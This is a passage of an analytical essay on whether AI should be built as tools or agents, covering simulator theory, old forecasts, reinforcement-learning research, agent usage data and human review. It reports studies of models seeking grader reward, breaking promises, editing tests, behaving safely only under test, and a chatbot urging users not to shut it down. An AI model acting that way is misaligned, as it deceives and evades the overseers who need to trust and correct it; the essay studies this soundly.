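*Simulators* argues against treating the model as an agent with the single goal of predicting text well, because such an agent should try to make its task easier, for instance by writing predictable text. Nothing in the training encourages that. Developers score a base model's predictions of existing text, and the model never writes anything during training whose consequences could improve its score.

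Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to show that a chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one. A person asks yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks what the object was, then has the chatbot generate that last answer again. Sometimes it names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot doesn't settle on a character either, but keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation continues.

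They wrote that the simulator "has no agency of its own", but they didn't find this very comforting. For safety, it makes little difference whether the system is acting for itself or only in character. If a chatbot with access to email and a bank account plays a swindler, the victim loses real money. Plenty of science fiction features an AI that attacks people to protect itself, and a model trained on such stories can play that part.

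The simulator account explains well why GPT-3 seemed to be an oracle to one user and a scheming agent to another, but it applies less securely to the products most people use. Shanahan and colleagues restricted their argument to base models and warned that reinforcement learning may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. Developers use reinforcement learning to make one character, the helpful assistant, much more stable than the rest. *Simulators* draws a similar contrast with systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network and the agent are usually the same thing. The more a company trains a model to be a particular agent, the less the model resembles a simulator that could produce any character.

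### The claim that AI is always a tool

Other writers deny that software can be an agent in any setting. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) replies to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan, who studies digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can monitor and reflect on what it does. In Margaryan's view, machines can't currently do this, so AI is an advanced tool that should remain under human control.

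Margaryan also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because real collaborators must be capable of comparable intentions or moral responsibility. Calling AI a rival, Margaryan argues, transfers agency from people to "those who design and control the machines", although it seems to transfer it to the machines themselves. Margaryan does not spell out the consequence for blame, but if people say the software acted, they may forget to ask who built it and who set it to work.

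This is a claim about responsibility, and it can be true whatever the software is able to do. Engineers call a program an agent based only on what it does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their account doesn't require humanlike mental states, since a robot can cross a room without having human beliefs about it. If the hotel's program deletes the booking records during the engineer's lunch, it is an agent in the engineers' sense, because it chose the command and nobody approved it. It may lack everything Margaryan requires of an agent, and the hotel or the software company still has to answer for the loss.

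Calling a system an agent also needn't excuse the people in charge of it. Employees are full agents, yet employers usually have to pay for harm their employees do at work. But an employee can share the blame, lose a job or go to prison, and a program can't, so calling it an agent may wrongly suggest that it can be held responsible. The rule against blaming software in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would address this directly, whichever word people used.

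The word "tool" can also mislead people. Dron shares Margaryan's concern for human agency but comes to the opposite conclusion. A sponge is a tool because a person does something with it, whereas a dishwasher does the washing itself. Generative AI is more like the dishwasher, except that it also uses tools and nobody designed exactly how it works, so Dron calls it a "metatool". Users who think of it as a tool overestimate their own part in the result and expect the AI to be more predictable than it is. If the hotel's engineer thinks of the program this way, leaving it unattended over lunch will seem safe.

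A system's design matters more than its label in the choice between tool AI and AGI. Advocates of tool AI want systems that leave decisions to people, and a company doesn't achieve that by calling an unattended program a tool.

### What training adds to the model

An engineer can set up a finished model as either a tool or an agent in an afternoon, and to that extent the view that they are two uses of one system is right. The view is less accurate about training, because developers now train models with their use as agents in mind. Anthropic describes an agent as four components (model, harness, tools and environment), all of which affect what it does. During training, the company puts its models in ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause and ask. A harness can force a model to stop before each action, but when it doesn't, whether the model stops at the right moment depends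 largely on that training.

These settings depend on a suitable model. Anthropic does not offer auto mode with some of its older models, and the mode also encourages the model to keep working without stopping to ask questions. A model that works well in a chat window may fail in auto mode if it loses track of the job after ten steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect changes inside a model, such as better reasoning, to raise its autonomy and the complexity of the goals it can handle, even without new permissions.

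Training for unattended work can also change a model in ways that persist without the harness. Suppose developers reward a model whenever the tests pass, and it learns that rewriting the tests is an easy way to earn the reward. In a chat window, it has only a tool's permissions and can't edit anything, but it may still advise the engineer to change the test because of habits it acquired as an agent. A model's permissions don't show whether long training of this kind could also give it aims of its own.

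Even Feng and colleagues, who present autonomy as a design decision, allow for some of this in their proposed certificates. A certificate would cover a particular model with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. The hotel would therefore need a new certificate after switching to a newer model, even if the engineer changed none of the permissions.

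## Whether general ability brings goals of its own

An engineer needs only seconds to revoke an AI's permission to edit files. If training had given the AI goals of its own, changing its permissions would not remove them, and the AI might pursue them even when it could only give advice. The oldest dispute between defenders and critics of tool AI is whether capable systems acquire their own goals through training.

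Critics expected a generally capable system to have goals of its own because good planning requires ranking outcomes as better or worse. To plan a cure for a disease, for example, a system has to reject an enormous number of plans that wouldn't work. Karnofsky agreed that a planner needs a scoring rule, but thought the rule could come from the user with each request and stop applying once the program had answered. He and the critics disagreed about whether a system that plans well will end up with a goal that it keeps from one request to the next.

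### Scoring the 2012 forecasts

Shortly after the release of GPT-4, Ben West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Karnofsky or Yudkowsky had been right about tool AI, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* Karnofsky had predicted that a tool-AGI was possible and should be the default picture of how AGI would work. Yudkowsky, in West's summary, had more cautiously claimed that tool AI would not be trivial to build and was not obviously the way people should or would develop AGI.

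JP Addison answered that "both were fairly wrong". Single systems had become useful for many more things than the tool camp had predicted, yet they were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had expected such general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky's essay, Addison judged it less harshly, because its main argument was that AGI need not be an agent, and the language models of 2023 supported this. Addison still thought that AI would probably become agentic.

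Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the models were so passive. He noted that they predict people, who are agents, and that "Sydney", a character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted, had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that GPT-4 could pass a law school admission test, but its testers had to coax it into showing even rudimentary agency. Both observations fit the simulator account of language models.

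Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also replied. He said he would consider himself very wrong if the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years, unless a coordinated slowdown was the reason. By "basically autocomplete" he meant systems that could neither take a long series of actions without people nor learn as they went along.

His deadline is April 2028, but the result is already clear. Kokotajlo would lose only if AI systems had all of these failings together, and by 2026 coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code could take hundreds of actions on a single job. Whether such agents learn as they work is more debatable, because their harnesses keep notes while the model itself usually stays the same, but the answer can't change the result.

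Kokotajlo also wrote that AI was heading towards almost exactly the kind of agents that the Singularity Institute had worried about, which had goals of their own. A coding agent that takes hundreds of actions because a customer asked for a bug fix would pass his test whether or not it had goals of its own, so passing the test doesn't confirm this part of his forecast.

With GPT-4 and its successors counted as general AI, the forecasts come out roughly as follows.

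| Forecast | April 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: a general AI can run as a tool | Right: GPT-4 answered questions in many fields without acting | Still right: the same models can work as plain chatbots or as agents |
| Karnofsky: this is the default picture of AGI | Right | Mostly wrong: developers now train their leading models for use as agents |
| Yudkowsky: tool AI is not trivial to build | Right, but training supplied the parts that nobody could specify | The same |
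| Yudkowsky: people won't obviously develop AGI as a tool | Undecided | Right |
| The institute, as Karnofsky described it: any AGI will be an agent | Wrong | Wrong about what is possible, much closer on what companies build |

Karnofsky was therefore more accurate about what was possible than about what would happen. His own opinions have also changed a lot since 2012, as another participant in the discussion pointed out.

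The same question appeared on LessWrong. One commenter credited Karnofsky with making his prediction so early, but thought Gwern's was "winning out in the end" because companies were turning language models into agents as fast as possible.

RobertM, a commenter replying to West, thought the distinction between tools and agents was confused. RobertM argued that anything better than people at making plans that change the world "has to be aiming at something", and that it hardly matters whether its makers also let it act. That may be true of each plan, but it doesn't follow that the system aims at the same thing every time.

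### Goals that users supply

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The agent searches one website, fails to load another, tries a third and books a ticket. The next day, the customer asks for the most comfortable flight, and the agent books one that costs three times as much. It pursued a goal on both days, but each goal came from the customer and ended when the job was done. The agent works like Karnofsky's program, except that it executes the action instead of reporting it.

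A standing aim would be one the agent pursued on both days, whatever the request. For example, it might always choose the booking that would earn it the best rating, and describe the flight accordingly. Only an aim of this kind would count against Karnofsky's picture of software without motives. It would give the system a reason to mislead its user, so even a program that only reports might have the problem of the hidden agent.

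Some early critics thought that the goals people give an AI would be dangerous enough, even if it developed none of its own. In 2017 Nate Soares, whose institute Karnofsky had criticised, used the example of an AI told to fill a cauldron. If it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, it may keep pouring until it floods the room, since extra water makes success slightly more certain. Being switched off would reduce that probability, so the AI also has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

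One LessWrong commenter, replying to the question about the 2012 forecasts, argued that a robot controlled by a language model would just fill the cauldron, without flooding anything, and stop if asked. Another suggested that this is because a model that has learned to imitate people interprets "fill the cauldron" as a request for enough water and no more. Chatbots' success at ordinary requests is good evidence that a general system need not take its instructions to extremes. It is weaker evidence about deception or power-seeking, as the first commenter acknowledged. A third commenter objected that none of this would matter if somebody trained a system to pursue one simple goal relentlessly, but that worry is more about training than about general ability.

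Researchers have started to measure how firmly models pursue the goals that people give them. Success rates are a poor guide, because a model that fails may lack the skill or may have it and not use it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a given goal. Suppose a model would complete a task 80% of the time if it fully used its separate skills, but it succeeds only 60% of the time. The 20-point gap reflects a lack of goal-directedness, not ability. Across four main tasks, they found that most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

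*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined an agent more closely. The agent performed well when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve one goal to reach another. But it did worse as tasks became harder, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it.

If a stray cue can distract an agent, the agent doesn't much resemble the relentless planner in the cauldron story. But both evaluations measure commitment to an assigned goal, so neither can rule out that a model has a lasting goal of its own. A model with a hidden goal might also use less than its full ability on the assigned task, and so score low for goal-directedness.

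### What comes after prediction

GPT-3 and GPT-4 got most of their breadth from training to predict text. Developers now follow this training with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts at tasks. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that this stage now uses more computing power overall than the original training on text, and that it covers about a million practice environments. The developers of a model called Beam trained it on text with 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which is at least 70% more chip time.

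These two stages allow a rough test of whether general ability alone produces goals. If it did, models should have shown goals after learning to predict text, before reinforcement learning. They could imitate people with goals, but nobody has found a lasting goal behind the characters they played, so broad prediction did not by itself produce an agent. If later models have acquired goals, reinforcement learning is the more likely source.

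### Pleasing the grader

A model can get a high score by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader checks and producing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking. It is a good candidate for a lasting goal, because it could carry over from task to task whatever the user wanted. It is also hard to detect, since a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model do the same thing whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

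The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing company Apollo Research, got around this by changing what models believed about their grader. The experiment had four steps:

1. They invented two opposite worlds. In one, OpenAI's automated grader favours one way of writing a program and users prefer an alternative. In the other, the grader and the users swap preferences.
2. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
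3. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study on the documents from each world.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each one wrote code in a particular style.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of a style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'. The two had to have opposite preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, so they gave the model no examples of AI behaviour to copy.

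To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law across three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, which required training 36 separate copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the early and late versions. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more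 responsive to whatever the documents described.

Another experiment had higher stakes than the one on quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

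| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents had not taught it to lie. It became honest when it believed that honesty would score well, and stayed dishonest when it believed that only its developers' leaders cared about honesty. A test in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report gave a similar result.

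These findings come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI sold. The trend was clear on short Python problems and in the promise test, but mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

The late version was both more capable and more heavily trained, which makes it harder to tell whether ability or reward was responsible. Højmark and colleagues considered several alternative explanations, including that later versions might absorb the documents better, and found none adequate. They could separate the two causes more clearly in two open models that the non-profit Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which the models could pass by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, this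 training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning to edit tests probably adds little general ability, so what the training rewarded is the more likely cause.

Some evidence also comes from a released model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, the model increasingly reasoned about graders during training without mentioning them in its written reasoning. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

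Nobody programmed o3 to want to please the grader. This counts against Karnofsky's assumption that software has no motives unless a programmer supplies them, and the objection would apply even to a model that only produced reports. But this is much less than his opponents feared, because a model can try to score well on its current task without having any plan for the distant future. The experiments also don't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not on others.

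vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This may be because the documents failed to change what Olmo believed. Højmark and colleagues had warned about this problem, having revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Olmo 3 also probably received far less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

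### Why varied training may favour general habits

The o3 experiments show that a habit spread, but not why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for this question. A trait is any tendency that a model shows in some share of its attempts, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare them. The researchers tested it in experiments on several models and training set-ups.

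The basic logic of selection is familiar from evolutionary biology. In a simple version, if a trait appears in a share *p* of attempts, each round of training changes that share by roughly:

change in *p* ∝ *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

If a model earns the same reward for trying to please the grader as for trying to do the intended job, training does not reinforce one over the other. But if the grader has a loophole, attempts in which the model looks for what the grader checks earn more reward, so training makes them more common.

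The variety of training environments may matter too, because a habit that works in all of them gets more practice than one that works in only one. Suppose a developer can run a million training attempts. If they are spread over ten environments, each gets 100,000 attempts, which is plenty for the model to learn a separate trick for each. If they are spread over 100,000 environments, each gets only ten, too few for the model to learn most tricks specific to one environment. Working out what the grader will check may help in every environment, so that habit can benefit from all million attempts however many environments there are.

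*Physics of RL*, an earlier post built around a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor. Current training, with a million environments, is already highly varied.

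However, the same argument applies to every widely useful habit. Reading instructions carefully and checking one's work also help in most environments, and so does doing what the user meant, provided the graders reward it. In 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted when people tried to undermine them.

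The quality of the graders therefore matters a great deal. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes language models trained in four controlled environments with small loopholes. The models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, overstating their confidence in their answers, and tampering with a score they could access. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as a shortcut became more common, so a developer who tracked only performance would not have noticed the shortcut. Some shortcuts spread through further training.

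Training on outcomes thus pushes models towards agency. It makes them better at pursuing whatever goal a user supplies, and it can lead them to pursue the score itself. A developer who wanted neither effect could stop rewarding outcomes, as in the Scientist AI proposal, but would have to give up the stage of training that now uses most of the computing power and makes coding agents worth buying.

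## Whether tools can compete with agents in practice

Developers invest heavily in training on outcomes because customers pay for systems that get things done. Gwern goes further and predicts that systems that only advise will lose out to agents, because human approval takes time and money. By 2026, researchers and companies had published figures on what people connect to their AI systems, how much work still goes through a person, and how much more people produce with these systems. Most of these figures come from software, where agents are strongest, so the pressure on tools should be easiest to see there.

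### What people install

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted the functions that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for agents to call. MCP is a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Developers bundle the functions into packages called servers, such as one for reading and editing a Google calendar.

Stein collected 177,436 functions from 19,388 public servers, covering the period from November 2024, when the standard appeared, to February 2026. A language model sorted each function by its direct effect. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning checked 100 functions each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

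| Kind of function | What it lets an agent do | Examples | Share of published functions | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read data | Searching the web, looking up tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Analyse data or ideas | Calculators, planning aids | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Change something outside the agent | Editing files, sending email, clicking a mouse, transferring cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

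Although developers mostly publish functions that read information, most downloads are now of functions that take actions. The share of downloads going to action functions rose from 27% to 65% over the period, and from 21% to 71% among functions released by registered companies. Functions that control a web browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the increase.

The economic argument would predict this, but the method has large gaps. People may download a server without using it, and Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. The count also assumes that everyone who installs a server uses every function in it, so a person who installs the calendar package just to check appointments adds to the total for editing them. It omits private software and most of the ready-made connections inside chatbots. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying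 out.

The study also doesn't measure autonomy, which Stein treats as a separate matter of how people configure an agent. An agent that asks before every edit uses the same function as one that edits files all night without asking. One survey that Stein cites found that 68% of those deploying agents restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. The study also leaves out people who use plain chatbots, because it covers only those who have already decided to connect a model to something. The downloads are good evidence that customers want AI that can act, but much weaker evidence that they want it to act unsupervised.

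### How much work still goes through people

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it. In one complex migration, agents and developers working together moved old code to a new system six times faster than a similar job would have gone a year earlier. A company can evidently gain a lot from AI while people still review its work.

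Figures from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, show AI making most code changes while people still direct most of the work. By September 2026 AI was making 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The changes are grouped into pull requests, which colleagues can check before adding them to a shared program. Only 11.9% of pull requests needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts themselves.

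The cut-off is crude, since a pull request with three brief instructions counts as human-steered and one with two long, detailed instructions counts as autonomous. The 88% therefore measures how often people took part, but not how much they contributed. Some may have supplied the central idea, while others may have only told the agent to continue.

It is also unclear how much this human involvement slows the laboratory down. The safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), one of Google's leading models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Although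 that phrase usually suggests AI that improves itself without people, here it meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which could describe a very good tool.

Anthropic seems to have gained more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Settling the dispute over tools would also require knowing how much of the gain would remain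 if a person approved every step, which neither company's headline figure shows.

### Where the bottleneck is

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured by how many of each engineer's pull requests were merged into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends.

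The announcement changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with practice, and the company came close to its target in the tenth month. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gains were almost all in newer code. He and his colleagues consider the company a best case, because it paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, and they caution that developers chose when to start.

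The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and people could no longer keep up with the demand for reviews. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved the code without comment. This closely resembles the rubber-stamping that Gwern described. A target for output was enough to erode human review without anyone deciding to abandon it.

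The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught few mistakes, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. But these measures count only problems that somebody noticed. Review also teaches colleagues how a program works, and a company may not notice that it lacks this knowledge until there is a serious failure.

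At this company, then, writing code was no longer the main constraint, and checking it had become one. He and his colleagues also caution that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity. Before merged code becomes a product that anyone uses, somebody still has to decide what to release and find people who want it.

Letting an agent merge its own code would relieve the reviewers but would not bring in customers. If a company is limited by demand, Amdahl's law implies that it would gain very little from dropping human approval, however fast the agent writes. The pressure to remove people is real, as this company's reviewers discovered, but it may be weaker than a doubling of output would suggest.

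### Whether tools can deliver the benefits

Tools could lose the market for programming and still provide what many people hope to get from AGI, such as cures and scientific discoveries. The usual example is AlphaFold, a narrow, passive program that did something no person could. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) says it solved a problem that had confounded biologists for decades, predicting the shape a protein folds into. Two of AlphaFold's designers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, received a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

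A biologist with AlphaFold easily outperforms AlphaFold alone, because the program can't choose which protein to study or find out whether a drug that fits it is safe. But AlphaFold was never designed to work alone. The comparison that matters now is between a biologist with AlphaFold and a general agent that can use AlphaFold too, and the program's past success doesn't show which would do better. Protein folding was also unusually well suited to a narrow tool, since it is a single question, much more clearly defined than how to cure a disease, and experiments had already supplied many answers to learn from.

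Medicine offers a more direct test because researchers can give the same cases to a doctor, an AI and the two together. Autor, an economist at MIT, and Manyika, who works at Google, describe a 2024 experiment in which MIT researchers tested CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest scans. The tool was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists, but giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. A typical radiologist using the tool was therefore probably still less accurate than the tool alone.

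The radiologists had trouble knowing when to trust CheXpert. They often overruled it when it was confident, and often abandoned their own better judgement when it was unsure. It gave them a prediction but little insight into the reasons behind it, so they could only accept or reject it. Autor and Manyika blame the design, arguing that the developers built a substitute for a radiologist and then gave it to radiologists as an assistant. The radiologists still had something to add, because doctors rely on medical histories and conversations that the tool couldn't use.

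Another study, published in *PNAS* in 2025, had a more encouraging result. It compared doctors, five leading AI models, and combinations of the two on 2,133 "mystery" medical cases. According to Autor and Manyika, the combinations were right on roughly 85% more cases than doctors alone and 15 to 20% more than an AI alone. Doctors usually spotted the clues that a model missed, and the models caught clues that doctors missed.

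Those percentages are relative. If an AI alone solved 50 cases out of 100, a doctor and the AI together would solve about 58 to 60, and doctors alone would solve 31 or 32. A person with the tool did beat the AI here, but most of the improvement over unaided doctors came from the AI. A hospital would have to decide whether solving another eight to ten cases, which is obviously worthwhile for those patients, justifies the cost of a doctor's time.

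As an AI improves, a doctor reviewing its answers has to be better at spotting errors to improve on its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the doctor wrongly overrules one in 20 of its right answers. That spoils four answers, so the doctor must correct more than four of the 20 wrong ones to improve the total. That seems achievable. But if the system got 95 cases right, the same rate of wrongful overruling would spoil about five answers, and the doctor would have to correct all five of the system's errors just to make up for them.

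So a human partner can still help, but as the AI improves, clumsy intervention is more likely to make the result worse. The same happened in centaur chess, where humans and computers play as a team. But a doctor, unlike a chess player, may know something about the patient that the computer hasn't been told.

### How people and machines share the work

How a system divides work between people and machines can matter as much as how capable it is. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off and returned control to the pilots. They had little recent practice flying by hand, faced at least 19 warning and caution messages, and put a sound aircraft into a fatal stall. Autor and Manyika use the accident to argue against keeping experts idle until the machine fails. The company whose reviewers approved code without comment may have been creating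 a similar problem, though with much less at stake.

A head-up display, unlike an autopilot, does none of the flying. It shows flight data on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. Yet airlines have found that their aircraft suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with this display than when an automatic system lands the plane. This is perhaps the clearest case of a person with a tool outperforming full automation. Part of the advantage is that if the display fails, the pilot already has both hands on the controls.

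Companies sometimes automate too early, and competition can take years to correct the mistake. General Motors opened a "factory of the future" in Michigan in 1984, expecting robots to replace nearly all the workers. The robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, but the company didn't close the plant until 1992.

Autor and Manyika attribute such failures to a difference in standards. An automatic system has to work almost perfectly, since nobody would accept a lift that regularly stopped between floors, while a tool such as a stethoscope only has to improve a doctor's work. This difference favours tools while AI is unreliable, but the advantage fades as AI becomes reliable.

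### Which tasks favour agents

The value of human approval depends on four quantities. It is worth paying for when:

share of errors the person catches × error rate × cost of an error > cost of the check

Here the share of errors caught should be net of any mistakes the reviewer introduces. A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors, so that review is never worth paying for. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $20, the AI gets 2% of jobs wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors. Checking then pays if an error costs more than $2,000. If a better model gets only 0.2% of jobs wrong and the reviewer still catches half, an error has to cost more than $20,000.

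Agents do best where errors do little harm or a machine can find them. Much programming fits this description, since automated tests catch many faults and engineers can usually undo a bad change. Mathematics fits even better, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. People with tools do better where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to undo, and where the person has information that the system lacks. Diagnosis currently meets those conditions, as does landing an airliner. Many jobs contain work of both kinds, so a company may let an agent test a program unsupervised but require an engineer to approve its release.

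This calculation assumes that whoever saves the $20 also pays for the errors. Often someone else pays, and then law and liability largely determine whether an agent or a tool is used. Stein found that public functions for high-stakes occupations tend to cover the lower-stakes parts of the job. For example, some medical functions let agents process images but not authorise prescriptions. A more accurate model would not by itself give an agent the authority to prescribe.

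Finance is an exception. The number of public MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and payments are shifting towards cryptocurrency, where transfers are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight. A payment error can be costly and permanent, which should favour a human check, but the loss may fall on the customer rather than the developer who left the check out. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers. The agent could still find the account and prepare the payment, but the customer would have to confirm it.

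## How the line between narrow AI and AGI has moved since 1950

An AI that prepares a bank transfer and waits for the customer to confirm it is a tool by some definitions and an AGI by others. Researchers, companies and now a government have defined machine intelligence in many incompatible ways since 1950. This history is the main support for the argument that "AGI" has no fixed meaning and that "tool AI or AGI" is therefore a false choice.

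### Conversation, cars and coffee

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, and replaced the question with an "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then guesses which is which. The machine does well if judges often guess wrong. Loukides (2022) argues in *Closer to AGI?* that Turing was exploring what human intelligence means, not defining it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran adds, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title.

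Turing's imitation game requires breadth. The judge can change the subject at any time, so a program that can discuss only chess will lose. The game does not require expertise. In Turing's sample conversation, the machine takes about half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets a total that is 100 too low. The game also does not require autonomy. The machine only has to reply, so an oracle could win.

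Machines have now passed the Turing test. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognized the actual humans as human, as Johnson reported for the university.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked for much more in 1970. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes his forecast that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. No chatbot can pass either test, because both include physical tasks.

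Researchers gradually dropped physical tasks from the definition of AGI. Computers turned out to be good at much that people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, and bad at things people find easy, such as folding laundry, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer connected to the internet. This unannounced change made the test for AGI much easier, whereas people who complain about moving goalposts usually mean that critics keep making it harder.

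### Chess, Go and one model for 600 tasks

Loukides recalls that after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, it was easy to say that "the ability to play chess isn't really what we mean by intelligence". The same thing happened after AlphaGo mastered Go. Musser writes that the field used to respond to every such advance by redrawing the boundary between people and machines to keep them firmly apart.

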